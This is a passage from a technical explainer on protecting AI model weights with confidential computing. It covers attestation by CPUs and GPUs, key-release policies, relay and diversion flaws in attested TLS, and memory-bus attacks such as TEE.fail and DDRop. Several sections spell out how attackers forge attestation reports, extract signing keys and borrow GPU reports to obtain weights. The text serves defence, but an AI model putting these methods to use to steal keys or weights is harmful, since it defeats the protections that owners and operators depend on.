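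4. The GPU signs its own report, which contains the challenge and measurements of its firmware and settings.
5. The broker checks both signatures, looks for revoked certificates and compares the measurements with the values it expects.
6. If everything passes, the broker encrypts the weights' key with the virtual machine's public key and sends it.

The hash prevents the host from substituting a public key of its own. Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina, in *TLS and TEEs*, describe how Cocos AI, the confidential-computing system they develop, calculates it:

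report data = SHA3-512(public key ‖ challenge)

The sign ‖ means the two values are joined end to end. The broker repeats the calculation with the public key it received. If the host has swapped the key, the result differs from the one in the report, and the host can't change the report to match without invalidating the CPU's signature.

### What the CPU and the GPU sign

To trust a signature, the broker has to know whose key made it. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular holder. An AMD server signs the report with a key specific to its chip. AMD signs the certificate for that key with an intermediate key, and the certificate for the intermediate key with its root key. The broker has a copy of the root's public key and can check each signature in this chain. On an Intel server, a small protected program called the quoting enclave signs the reports,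 and its certificate chain ends at Intel's root key.

The most important field in the CPU's report is the launch measurement, a hash of the software the virtual machine started with. Changing one byte of that software changes the hash. Miladinovic and colleagues' policy also covers the kernel and bootloader, the chip's ID, the minimum firmware versions and the virtual machine's settings.

The GPU's chain starts from an identity key that NVIDIA burns into fuses on each H100. According to Nertney, NVIDIA keeps the public half and destroys every copy of the private half during manufacture. At each full reset, the GPU generates an attestation key to sign its reports, and the identity key signs a certificate for the attestation key. One or more intermediate certificates connect the identity key to NVIDIA's root.

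A genuine certificate can belong to a GPU that NVIDIA no longer trusts, so the broker checks with an NVIDIA service whether NVIDIA has revoked any certificate in the chain.

The broker then checks the GPU's measurements. The H100 can store up to 64 of them, each a hash of one or more related pieces of the GPU's state. NVIDIA publishes the expected values, called reference values, with every release of the driver and of the VBIOS, the firmware stored on the card. The two have separate release schedules, so the broker needs a set of values for each. Hashing all the registers and memory would be impractical, so NVIDIA measures only selected registers. A change to something unmeasured would not show up. Measurements that record security events or the user's settings have no fixed reference value, so the owner has to specify in the policy which values are acceptable.

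The CPU and the GPU each produce their own report, and neither report verifies the other chip. The software in the virtual machine links the two by opening an encrypted session with the GPU and fetching the GPU's report through it. The CPU's report shows that this software is the approved version. A broker that checked the two reports separately could accept a report from a GPU in another machine. The next section discusses this problem.

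### What a valid report leaves open

If all the checks pass, the owner knows that the reports were signed with keys belonging to genuine chips after the challenge was sent, and that the reports list approved firmware, settings and software. The owner still doesn't know several other important facts.

Attestation reports don't record where a server is, who can open its case, or whether someone has attached a probe to its memory bus. A server in a guarded room and the same model of server in a thief's workshop produce equally valid reports. Proving a machine's location requires separate methods.

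A measurement also identifies software without showing whether it is secure. If an approved serving program has a flaw that lets a user read its memory, the hash will still match on every machine that runs it. Each report describes the machine at only one moment, so a report the broker has already accepted can't reveal an intruder who exploits the flaw an hour later. Requesting a new report every few minutes helps only if the intrusion alters something the chips measure.

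The virtual machine's key pair may also be weak. The CPU signs whatever hash it receives without checking how the virtual machine made the key. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, point to CVE-2025-62626, a fault in AMD's Zen 5 processors in which an instruction for generating random numbers could return insufficiently random values while signalling success. They know of no attestation system that this fault broke. But an attacker who can guess the private key can decrypt the weights' key, and the report will still look valid.

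### Who has to be trusted

| Party | What the owner relies on it for | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| AMD or Intel | Keeping its signing keys secret; isolating the virtual machine | An attacker can fake a confidential virtual machine or read a real one |
| NVIDIA | The same for the GPU, plus honest reference values and revocation lists | The broker accepts a fake, altered or withdrawn GPU |
| Verification service, if the owner uses one | Doing the comparison correctly | The broker receives a "pass" for a GPU that failed |
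| Whoever approves software builds | Finding code that could leak the weights | A leaking program receives the key with a valid report |
| Whoever runs the key broker | Applying the policy and guarding the key | The key leaks without any attack on the hardware |

Outside checks on the chip makers are limited. ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, notes in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that the technology lacks security certifications, but still considers it a significant extra layer of defence. An owner can do the most about the last two rows, even on rented hardware.

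### Local and remote verification

An owner can compare the GPU's measurements with the reference values using their own copy of the verifier, or have NVIDIA do the comparison. NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service takes the report, checks the certificate chain, fetches the reference values and returns a signed token with the result. The owner's software then checks the token's signature and expiry time and applies its own policy.

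The remote service is easier to maintain, but the owner shouldn't leave every check to it. As Nertney described in 2023, the service stores used challenges for 24 hours to catch replayed reports, but each server instance keeps its own record. A replay that reached a different instance might pass, so the broker has to check that the result matches the challenge it sent. The service can also apply a policy that accepts known mismatches in the measurements. This can keep a harmless difference from blocking a whole fleet, but an owner who reads only the final "pass" could miss that it depended on an exception.

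NVIDIA's open-source local verifier checks the GPU from inside the confidential virtual machine, without using NVIDIA's remote verification service. It normally still contacts NVIDIA for revocation data and reference values, so NVIDIA must still be trusted. On a network with no outside connection, the verifier has to use stored copies of that data. If staff refresh them once a month, a GPU could keep passing the check for up to a month after NVIDIA revokes it.

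A verifier inside the virtual machine runs on the same machine it is checking. This is safe only if the CPU's report covers the verifier and the broker checks that report before relying on the verifier's result. For valuable weights, it is better to send the raw GPU report to the broker and compare it there with fresh lists from NVIDIA, because the host then has no influence over the program that does the comparison.

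### Strict and loose rules on firmware

A strict rule accepts only firmware versions that the owner has listed, while a loose one accepts any version above a minimum. Suppose a cloud provider updates the firmware on 100 servers overnight. Under the strict rule, none of them can get the key again until the owner approves the new version, so the service may be down in the morning. Under the loose rule, the servers restart normally, but with firmware the owner hasn't reviewed.

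Both rules block a host that reinstalls an old version with a known flaw, provided the owner removes that version from the list or raises the minimum as soon as the flaw becomes public. AMD's chip derives its signing key partly from the firmware version, so downgraded firmware signs with a different key and can't pass as the newer version. For the GPU, even a loose rule depends on NVIDIA's reference values, because the remote service rejects any driver version it has no values for.

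A strict list of approved versions suits a developer who has a few dozen servers and controls their maintenance. For a large rented fleet, it is more realistic to require a minimum version and set a deadline for each urgent update, because staff tend to switch checks off after repeated outages.

### Reports that arrive over the wrong connection

Besides checking attestation reports, the broker must verify which machine is at the other end of the connection. TLS, the protocol behind https, normally does this with a certificate that ties the server's key to a long-term identity such as a domain name. Attested TLS adds an attestation report to the connection, and in several designs the report replaces the certificate.

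Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden led two studies of how these checks can fail. In *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026) found that neither Intel's RA-TLS nor a proposed internet standard verifies the server's identity, so someone who controls the network can divert a connection to any machine that runs the same software in a TEE. Sardar (2025) had already pointed out that this machine may be in the same data centre or a different one. The diversion is harmless if the other machine is secure, but an attacker who has broken one TEE anywhere, perhaps by tapping its memory at home, can divert other people's connections to it and every check will pass.

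The other study concerns relay attacks, in which the attacker's machine sits in the middle and passes off a genuine machine's report as its own. In *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026) tested seven ways of tying a report to a connection during the handshake, while TLS is still setting the connection up. An SC Media news brief, *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), wrongly presented the seven tests as part of the diversion work, which concerns a different attack that needs a different remedy.

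| What the report contains | Where it was in use |
|---|---|
| The random number from the client's TLS greeting | Meta's AI system, in its earlier design |
| A separate random challenge from the client | No system named |
| A value computed from the client's greeting (the "early exporter") | No system named |
| The server's public key | No system named |
| Challenge and early exporter | No system named |
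| Challenge and public key | Cocos AI 0.8.2, Edgeless Systems' Contrast, a Confidential Computing Consortium project, Meta's updated specification |
| Challenge, public key and early exporter | A draft internet standard |

The researchers used ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks. They wanted each method to guarantee that if a client accepts report e on a connection with secret x, and the server issued e on a connection with secret y, then x equals y. None of the seven methods prevented relay attacks.

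If the report contains only the number from the client's greeting, an attacker can easily forward that number to a genuine machine, get a valid report back and hand it to the client, who then encrypts data to the attacker. Adding the server's public key to the report makes this harder, because the attacker needs the matching private key to complete the handshake. An attacker who has stolen that key can still carry out the attack.

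A report sent during the handshake can't fix this completely. TLS derives the key for application data from all the messages up to the end of the server's part of the handshake, including the report, so the server has to produce the report before that key exists.

### CVE-2026-33697 and the response

The National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, published in March 2026, lists the flaw as affecting Cocos AI versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 on both AMD and Intel servers. To exploit it, an attacker must first extract the private TLS key through physical access, a side channel or a flaw in how the processor executes instructions ahead of time. No patch was available when the entry was published. It recommended current firmware and strict policies that check every available field, but these measures only reduce the risk.

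The severity of the flaw depends on how hard one thinks that first step is. The entry gives it a score of 7.5 out of 10, which Sardar and colleagues compare with scores of 5.9 or less for recent attacks on the hardware itself. They conclude that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in confidential computing. But the comparison makes the hardware look more secure than it is, because some physical attacks have no score at all, since the chip makers treat them as out of scope. The US standards agency NIST also rated the Cocos AI flaw lower. Its ratings, as recorded in CVEfeed's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026), work out to 6.3, mainly because NIST assumed an attacker who already has access to the machine.

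Anjuna, which sells confidential-computing software, argues in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* that the researchers broke one protocol construction but left the hardware and remote attestation intact. This fairly describes the relay attack. Diversion is harder to dismiss as a flaw in one protocol, because any scheme that checks only the type of machine and its software will accept a different machine of the same type running the same software.

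The researchers first reported the problem in October 2025, and Cocos AI published its advisory, GHSA-vfgg-mvxx-mgg7, in March 2026. In July, the Confidential Computing Consortium project archived its code, one draft standard was withdrawn, and Edgeless Systems published an advisory. Privasys moved two of its libraries to attestation after the handshake in September. Sardar and colleagues' draft from that month still lists Contrast and Meta's system as vulnerable.

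Some later advisories describe simpler mistakes. Cocos AI's software for AMD servers could accept a report whose data field was empty or missing, so the report wasn't tied to anything. Contrast's automatically generated policies failed to detect some substituted software images. Both flaws have severity scores above 9, and neither advisory mentions a stolen key.

To remedy this, the researchers attest after the handshake. Both ends then compute a value from the connection's shared secret, and the virtual machine puts that value in its report. An attacker in the middle has one connection to the client and another to the genuine machine, with different secrets, so the values don't match. Miladinovic and colleagues note the drawback that some data can flow before attestation finishes. This hardly matters for key release, since the broker can withhold secrets until the report has passed.

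Other proposals are at an earlier stage. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) ties the report to the server's public contribution to the key exchange, without changing the application. Sardar and colleagues argue that a relay-proof report needs a shared secret, and this contribution is public. *TEE Anchor* (2026) addresses diversion by proving which organisation a machine belongs to. SEAT, a new working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, is developing attested TLS. Sardar (2026) describes SEAT as the first group there with formal analysis in its charter.

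Owners can take two precautions without waiting for a standard. If they encrypt the weights' key to the public key in the report, as in the six steps above, a relay attacker without the matching private key receives only ciphertext. Checking the chip's ID against an approved list prevents diversion to an unknown machine. Developers with their own data centre can record the IDs when they install the servers, but cloud customers have to trust the IDs their provider gives them.

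### The Weight Custody Manifest

Most attestation software protects a user's data from the operator. In September 2026, the confidential-computing company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest, a proposed open standard for model owners. It lets a developer attach signed conditions to encrypted weights. The weights stay encrypted on a customer's hardware until that hardware proves it meets the conditions.

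*A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an exchange that follows the same pattern as the six steps, but with a GPU report only where the developer's conditions require one. The developer can also withdraw access later, which can stop the next key release but can't erase weights that the machine's operator has already extracted.

OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an H100 and on separate AMD and Intel confidential servers at Azure and Google Cloud. The public demonstration is much weaker evidence because it runs the broker and the workload in one ordinary Python process, with synthetic reports and a placeholder key. The test suite's 91 cases use made-up root certificates and skip the cryptographic check of the GPU. Passing them shows that the code follows its own rules, but a buyer still needs to test it on the actual servers. OPAQUE acknowledges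 that a valid signature looks the same whether it was made by the chip or by a thief with a key extracted from the chip.

The standard is a developer preview from one company. For now, it is mainly useful as a common format for conditions that owners would otherwise write into their own scripts.

### A release policy for one model

Suppose the 70 GB model from earlier runs on one H100 in a rented AMD server. The model's owner operates the broker and could set these conditions for releasing the key.

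| Condition for releasing the key | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|
| Both reports answer a challenge that the broker issued in the last minute and has not accepted before | The host replays a report from before it changed the machine |
| Both certificate chains end at the makers' roots, with nothing revoked | Software imitates a protected machine, or the maker has withdrawn the chip |
| The CPU's and GPU's IDs are on the owner's list | An attacker diverts the request to another machine with the same software |
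| The launch measurement matches a build that two reviewers approved, and debugging is off | An altered program copies out the weights, or the host reads them through a debugging function |
| CPU firmware is at or above the current minimum, and the GPU's driver and VBIOS are on the list | The host reinstalls a version with a known flaw |
| All GPU measurements match the reference values, with confidential mode fully on | The GPU is in devtools mode or has altered firmware |
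| The CPU's report contains the hash of the virtual machine's public key and a value from the current TLS connection | The host substitutes its own key, or an attacker relays a genuine report |
| The request matches a planned start or restart | Someone quietly launches an extra copy or forces a reload |

If any condition fails, the broker refuses to release the key and alerts a person. The owner should test each refusal before the first real release, because a policy tested only with valid requests may be approving every request. The tests should include a used challenge, a report with an empty data field, a request from a GPU in devtools mode, and a request from a machine that isn't on the list.

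## Allowing for a tapped CPU memory bus

The broker's policy depends on the CPU's signature. If a thief can produce a valid CPU report for an unprotected machine, the broker checks its conditions against false information and sends the key. Since 2024, researchers have forged such reports in several ways, with equipment that cost $1,000 or less.

A CPU is easier to attack than a GPU with memory inside its package, because an attacker can insert an interposer between a server's memory module and its slot. A successful attack on the CPU also does more damage, because the confidential virtual machine that runs on the CPU holds the keys and fetches the GPU's attestation report. An attacker who controls that virtual machine, or can imitate it, gets the weights without attacking the GPU.

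### Encrypting the same value twice

Intel encrypts the memory of its confidential virtual machines with AES-XTS, and AMD uses a close relative, AES-XEX. Both mix the memory address into the encryption. In simplified form, the CPU computes a value T from the address of each 16-byte block and uses it twice:

T = AES(key 2, address)

ciphertext = AES(key 1, plaintext ⊕ T) ⊕ T

As before, ⊕ is XOR. Because T depends on the address, the same value stored at two addresses produces two different ciphertexts. But the formula contains no counter, so the same value at the same address always gives the same ciphertext until the key changes, as *TEE Anchor* explains. Cryptographers call this deterministic encryption.

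Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) demonstrate the weakness in a conference poster on their attack, TEE.fail. They stored zeros at an address, then ones, then zeros again, and watched the memory bus. The first and third ciphertexts matched. The table shows the effect with made-up ciphertexts, next to ones that a cipher with a counter might produce.

| Value stored | Ciphertext without a counter | Ciphertext with a counter |
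|---|---|---|
| 0000… | 8f3a… | 8f3a… |
| ffff… | 21c7… | 5be0… |
| 0000… | 8f3a… | c94d… |

Someone who sees only the middle column can't decrypt anything but can tell that the third value equals the first. If they also know the first value, they know the third.

Intel's older SGX technology, which protects single programs instead of whole virtual machines, originally protected memory better because it changed the encryption with every write and checked that data was current. It could protect only 512 MB, according to Chuang and colleagues, and Intel gave up those guarantees to cover up to 1 TB on servers. An integrity tree with counters in groups of eight, like the one described for HBM, needs eight levels for 512 MB and twelve for 1 TB. For 1 TB, the counters alone would take up 125 GB at 8 bytes each.

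*BadRAM* (De Meulemeester, Wilke and colleagues, 2025) compares what the current designs guarantee. Integrity means the CPU detects altered data, and freshness means it detects old data put back in place of newer data.

| Technology | Secrecy | Integrity | Freshness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Intel SGX | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Intel SGX for servers | Yes | No | No |
| Intel TDX | Yes | Yes | No |
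| AMD SEV-SNP | Yes | No | No |
| Arm CCA | Yes | No | No |

The "yes" for secrecy is qualified because matching ciphertexts leak information, though very little about weights. At one byte per weight, a 16-byte block holds 16 weights and has about 3 × 10^38 possible values, and the serving program normally writes each block only once, while loading the model. A thief can learn much more from data that takes only a few possible values, and the software that signs attestation reports handles such data.

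### From matching ciphertexts to a signing key

Each Intel server has a Provisioning Certification Key, and Intel issues a certificate for it. A small protected program uses this key to certify the quoting enclave that signs attestation reports. Anyone who has the key can certify a fake quoting enclave.

The program signs with ECDSA, a common signature scheme. For each signature it picks a new secret number k and multiplies a fixed point on an elliptic curve by k. To save time, it first prepares a table of small multiples of that point, then reads k a few bits at a time and fetches the matching entry for each piece. If it reads 4 bits at a time, the table has 16 entries and a 256-bit k needs 64 fetches.

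Chuang and colleagues built a dictionary of the ciphertexts that correspond to the table entries. Each time the program fetched an entry, they looked up its ciphertext to get the next few bits of k. Writing the code so that its timing doesn't depend on k, as programmers often do, doesn't prevent this, because the chosen entry still crosses the bus as one of a few recognisable ciphertexts.

Once k is known, the private key follows from school algebra. A signature consists of two public numbers, r and s, where

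s = (h + r × d) / k (mod n)

Here h is a hash of the signed message, d is the private key, and "mod n" means keeping only the remainder after division by a public number n. Rearranging gives

d = (s × k − h) / r (mod n)

If n = 23, h = 3, r = 4 and s = 20, and the dictionary shows that k = 5, then s × k − h is 97, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 23. Dividing that 5 by r means finding the number that, when multiplied by 4, also leaves a remainder of 5. The private key is therefore 7, since 4 × 7 = 28 = 23 + 5. The real n has 78 digits, but the calculation is the same and takes a computer almost no time.

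Chuang and colleagues needed only one signature to extract the key from a server with Intel's best security status, "UpToDate". They could then use the key to sign any TDX or SGX report on any computer. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 essay by a developer at the blockchain company Ritual, notes that their forged TDX report contained nonsensical measurements and still verified as UpToDate.

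### Attacks from BadRAM to DDRop

TEE.fail was the fourth of five related attacks. Some only read the traffic between the CPU and memory, and others change what the memory stores or returns.

| Attack | Target | Reads or alters | Cost | Access | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (2024) | AMD SEV-SNP | Alters | About $10 | One-time access to a memory module | Forged attestation |
| Battering RAM (September 2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Alters | Under $50 | Brief access to the motherboard | Reading and writing SGX memory; forged SEV-SNP attestation |
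| WireTap (September 2025) | Intel SGX with DDR4 | Reads | Under $1,000 | A tapped server for up to 45 minutes | Stolen SGX signing key |
| TEE.fail (October 2025) | Intel TDX and SGX, AMD SEV-SNP, all with DDR5 | Reads | Under $1,000 | A tapped server for 3 to 15 minutes | Stolen Intel signing key; keys stolen from inside an AMD virtual machine |
| DDRop (September 2026) | Intel TDX and SGX, AMD SEV-SNP, all with DDR5 | Alters | $159 in parts | One visit of a few minutes | Forged TDX measurement; a victim's memory in plaintext |

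All five assume that the attacker also controls the host's software, as a cloud operator does. TEE.fail would fit into a routine maintenance visit, though sources differ on how long it takes. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a description of it as a three-minute attack, while the Ritual developer's essay gives about 15 minutes.

BadRAM and Battering RAM both create aliases, which are pairs of addresses that lead to the same place in memory. The CPU guards the address that belongs to the protected virtual machine, but the attacker uses the other one to copy ciphertext out and put old ciphertext back. BadRAM does this by changing the size that a memory module reports. Kaspersky points out that the attacker needs no further physical access after that change, and that some modules might let the attacker make the change remotely.

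AMD fixed BadRAM with firmware that looks for aliases, and Intel's TDX already had a similar check. Battering RAM gets around these checks by creating the alias only after the server has started. KU Leuven, whose researchers helped develop both attacks, says Battering RAM shows that the underlying hardware is still exposed. Kovacs reports in SecurityWeek that no software or firmware update can fix it.

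WireTap returned to passively reading traffic on the memory bus. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* describes how researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University used it to extract an SGX attestation key. They then used a forged attestation report to join the test network of Secret, a blockchain whose machines share a master secret, and received that secret. A model owner's key broker similarly relies on an attestation report when it releases the key to a model.

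These results applied only to DDR4, which newer servers don't use. In TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues extended them to DDR5, tapping the memory bus for less than $1,000 with second-hand equipment. Earlier work had put the cost of tapping a memory bus at around $170,000. Intel lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6 as affected. These include the CPUs that TDX customers are likely to rent.

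The result on AMD was narrower. AMD's newest server chips hide a virtual machine's ciphertext from the hypervisor, but not from a device on the bus. Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from a standard cryptographic program inside the virtual machine, but they don't report stealing the key that signs AMD's attestation reports. On an AMD server, TEE.fail therefore threatens whatever keys the tenant's software uses, which could include the private TLS key needed for the relay attacks in the previous section.

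### Making a write disappear

The latest of the five is the most serious for an owner of weights. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, built an interposer that drops chosen writes to DDR5 memory. The memory keeps the old value, the CPU detects no error, and the old value decrypts correctly because TDX and SEV-SNP don't check freshness. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that the researchers describe it as the first attack to alter DDR5 traffic and the first to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system. DDRop also runs at the memory's full speed, whereas TEE.fail had to slow the bus down, which made that attack easier to notice.

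On TDX, DDRop targets the tables that translate a virtual machine's addresses into physical ones. Only Intel's trusted firmware may change these tables. The firmware first fills each new table with empty entries, but DDRop drops those writes, so the table keeps entries that the attacker left in that memory beforehand. The attacker's own virtual machine can then reach any physical address in the server.

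In one of two attacks, the researchers used this access to switch a victim's virtual machine into debug mode, which lets the host read its memory. They couldn't choose the value they wrote, because the victim's memory uses a different key and whatever they wrote decrypted to random bits. But each attempt had a 50% chance of turning debug mode on, so two attempts are enough on average. They then copied the victim's memory in plaintext and restored the original data, and the victim's attestation still looked normal. If that virtual machine had been serving a model, the copy could have included the key to the weights and any weights still in CPU memory.

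The other attack forges a launch measurement. The attacker starts a virtual machine with any software they like, then replaces its recorded measurement with that of an approved build. When the virtual machine requests a report, the CPU signs the false measurement with its genuine key. TEE.fail gives the attacker a key stolen from one CPU, and an owner who learns of the theft can refuse that CPU. DDRop requires no stolen key, and the report comes from the machine the owner expects.

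De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues report forged evidence only for TDX, but in 2026 other researchers showed that evidence can be forged on AMD without physical access. *Mior* (2026) describes how a malicious host can redirect the memory traffic of AMD's security processor to a device it controls. The processor's start-up checks pass, but the table that protects the virtual machines' memory is never properly set up, so the host can read that memory or forge reports. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) shows how to extract the secret seed for the report-signing keys of AMD's third-generation EPYC chips, also using only software.

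Someone who has the stolen seed can derive the signing key for any firmware version, which defeats AMD's safeguard against downgraded firmware. An update may patch the vulnerability that exposed the seed, but it can't change the seed itself, which is fixed in the chip. An owner therefore has little reason to rely on the firmware version in an attestation report from a third-generation EPYC server that other people have administered.

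### Using a forged report to get the weights

A thief who has extracted the signing key of one Intel server no longer needs that server. On an ordinary computer, the thief creates a key pair, asks the broker for the key to the weights and receives a fresh challenge. The thief then writes a CPU report that contains the hash of the public key and the challenge, along with the launch measurement of the approved software, and signs it with the extracted key. The launch measurement is not secret, because every genuine report contains it.

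The broker also requires a report from a GPU. An NVIDIA GPU in confidential mode signs whatever challenge its driver passes to it, and the signed report identifies the GPU but not the virtual machine that uses it. The thief can therefore forward the challenge to a genuine GPU somewhere else, perhaps one rented by the hour, and give its report to the broker. Both reports are fresh and validly signed, so the broker encrypts the key to the weights with the thief's public key. The thief can then decrypt the model file at home without a GPU.

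Chuang and colleagues tested the borrowing on dstack, Phala Network's toolkit for running programs in TDX, by presenting an NVIDIA report from a different computer as their own. Two applications, one a front end for a language model, passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without any protection. The team did not use this to steal a proprietary model, but the only remaining step would be for a broker to do what its policy allows.

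In this attack, the attacker forges the CPU's report, which is the only report that connects the GPU to a particular virtual machine. No part of NVIDIA's system fails. The GPU's keys, firmware and signature are all genuine, and its report accurately describes the GPU that signed it.

An operator who hosts the model can also steal keys from the server's memory instead of relying on the forgery. Chuang and colleagues extracted a private decryption key directly from the protected memory of a machine on the Secret network and used it to obtain the network's master key, without attacking the attestation system. The virtual machine in the release procedure also holds a private decryption key, so a tap in place while the model loads could expose the weights' key in a similar way.

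An attacker may be able to steal weights directly through ciphertext patterns when the CPU does the computing. A timeline on the security blog Unmitigated Risk lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack, as having extracted model weights this way. An attacker using this method has much less ciphertext to analyze when the model runs on a GPU, because the CPU handles the weights only during loading.

### Answering "it needs physical access"

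Intel and AMD have left the interposer attacks unfixed because their threat models exclude physical access. AMD announces no mitigations for TEE.fail in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), and none in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* for aliases created with access to the motherboard. Intel writes in *More Information on Encrypted Memory Frameworks for Intel Confidential Computing* (2025) that its memory encryption offers "limited confidentiality protection" against physical attackers, and no protection against altered or replayed data. Intel also told Chuang and colleagues that microcode, the updatable code inside a CPU, can't change the encryption engine.

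This position is consistent, and Intel had published the limits of its design in 2021. But it also means that a server vulnerable to TEE.fail keeps its "UpToDate" attestation status, so even a broker that requires current firmware will accept it. Intel declined to issue a CVE, the usual public identifier for a flaw, for WireTap and Battering RAM, and it has no firmware fix to require.

The need for physical access makes it hard for an outsider to tap a server at a large cloud provider. According to the Ritual developer's essay, the intruder would have to get past armed guards and biometric locks, attach equipment to a live system and leave, and many people could notice.

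A malicious operator faces none of these obstacles, because it owns the server, controls its software and can take it offline for maintenance. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues list rogue technicians, tampering during delivery and legal compulsion as other ways to get the few minutes of access that DDRop needs. Keeping the operator out is the main reason to pay for confidential computing, so the vendors' reply does not reassure a weight owner who worries about the operator.

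The reply is also weak against outsiders. If the broker accepts any genuine Intel CPU, they can buy a server with the same kind of CPU as the one that runs the model and tap it at home, where the data centre's guards can't stop them. This works because an attestation report doesn't show where the processor is, as Flashbots, an Ethereum research organisation, also notes.

Some people who build these systems don't think the systems should try to exclude the operator. The Ritual developer quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on Google's confidential virtual machines, as calling that threat model "a bad one". Glaze values confidential computing for making it too expensive to force a provider to hand over customers' data, and argues that no large provider would risk its business by ordering staff to steal. That argument is reasonable for a large cloud company, but much less reassuring for a small,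 little-known GPU rental firm hosting a model worth more than the firm itself.

### Repairing the memory encryption

A CPU with fresh counters and integrity checks would stop all five attacks in the table. The counters would prevent the matching ciphertexts that WireTap and TEE.fail rely on, and the checks would detect the old data that the other three leave in place. No current server CPU from Intel or AMD has both. *TEE Anchor* describes waiting for such hardware as unrealistic as of 2026, noting that Intel discontinued the version of SGX with these protections, partly because of its performance.

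Intel's fifth-generation Xeon and the Xeon 6 models with performance cores offer a partial remedy, a cryptographic integrity mode that stores a tag with the data in memory. Intel recommends it against attacks like Battering RAM. In DDRop, it would prevent the attacker from tampering with another customer's virtual machine, so the debug attack would fail. But the attacker could still forge the measurement of their own virtual machine, because they would be using their own key. The mode also doesn't stop TEE.fail, which doesn't alter data. TDX uses the weaker "logical" mode by default, so an owner should ask for the cryptographic mode and still plan for forged reports.

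Researchers have proposed designs with less overhead than a full integrity tree. *SecDDR* (2022) gives the memory module a small security circuit that shares a key and a counter with the CPU. The circuit and the CPU encrypt the tags on the link with a value that changes at every transfer, so a recorded tag is useless later. A dropped write should also put the counters out of step, which the CPU would detect. The design needs both new memory modules and new CPUs, and it remains a research proposal.

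Another option is to put the CPU's memory inside the package, as GPUs do with HBM. De Meulemeester, Wilke and colleagues list this as one of two principled remedies, the other being stronger cryptography, but note that it limits the amount of memory and makes it inflexible.

Even ideal encryption would leave the addresses visible. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2019) showed that an attacker could use them to learn what programs inside SGX were doing, and its countermeasures would require hiding the timing and volume of all memory traffic. This leak matters little for weights, since a program that loads a model reads the same addresses in the same order whatever the weights' values are. It matters more for keys if the software looks up different addresses for different key bits.

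### Tying the GPU's report to the virtual machine

Borrowing works because the GPU's report doesn't identify the virtual machine. To prevent this, the GPU would have to add something to the report that its driver can't choose, such as a value computed from the encrypted session between the GPU and the driver. The broker could then check that the virtual machine asking for the key is at the other end of that session. Including the virtual machine's public key in the challenge wouldn't help, because the borrowed GPU would sign that challenge too.

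It matters which chip signs the evidence for the connection. Intel's TDX Connect is meant to extend a TDX virtual machine's protection to GPUs and other devices. But if the evidence for the connection is in the CPU's report, a thief with the CPU's signing key can forge that evidence too.

A connection signed by the GPU would stop borrowing, but it wouldn't protect the weights. The thief could plug a genuine GPU into an unprotected server and open the session from there. The GPU can't check whether the virtual machine at the other end is protected, so it would sign a true statement about the connection, and the broker would still send the key to a forged virtual machine. The thief would now need to own, or at least fully control, a GPU, which is a small expense for someone stealing a valuable model.

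For the CPU to handle only ciphertext, the broker would have to encrypt the weights' key for the GPU itself, and the GPU would have to decrypt the model on its own die. The draft requirements by Thiergart and colleagues point in this direction, since they call for accelerators that protect a model even when an attacker controls the host. In NVIDIA's current confidential mode, the virtual machine decrypts the weights before sending them to the GPU.

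### Accepting only known machines

The one remedy an owner can use today is to release keys only to machines on a list. A stolen Intel signing key comes with a certificate for one CPU, so a thief who tapped a server at home can't use it to impersonate a server on the owner's list. Chuang and colleagues recommend such lists and report that, after TEE.fail, several blockchain projects adopted them or some form of location check.

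On rented hardware, the owner of the weights needs the provider to vouch for the machine, and the large clouds differ in what they offer. The table is based on the provider comparison in the Ritual developer's essay.

| Offer | Does the provider sign that the machine is in its data centre? | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud, TDX and SEV-SNP | No, though work was reportedly under way in 2026 | Anyone can run Google's published firmware elsewhere and get a similar-looking report |
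| Google Confidential Space | Yes, through a signed token | It runs only containers, not complete virtual machines |
| Microsoft Azure | Yes | The hardware report measures Microsoft's own software layer, and the tenant's measurements come through that layer |
| AWS Nitro | Yes | No memory encryption, so no protection from an AWS insider with physical access |

Intel has published a standard way to do this, called Platform Ownership Endorsement. The company that operates a server signs a statement that it controls the CPU with a certain ID, and the broker checks this statement along with the CPU's report. Resetting the CPU gives it a new ID, so the old statement no longer applies. This limits the use of a signing key stolen before the reset. Smaller hosting companies could use the scheme as easily as the large clouds. But its tools had not shipped when the essay appeared, so buyers should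 ask for a working demonstration.

*Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes a method that doesn't depend on Intel's scheme. It ties the virtual machine's report to the server's TPM, a security chip whose identity the cloud provider can confirm. A report from a machine in someone's basement would lack a matching TPM. *TEE Anchor* likewise has organisations vouch for the machines they run. Both are research designs, and both shift some trust from the chip maker back to the operator.

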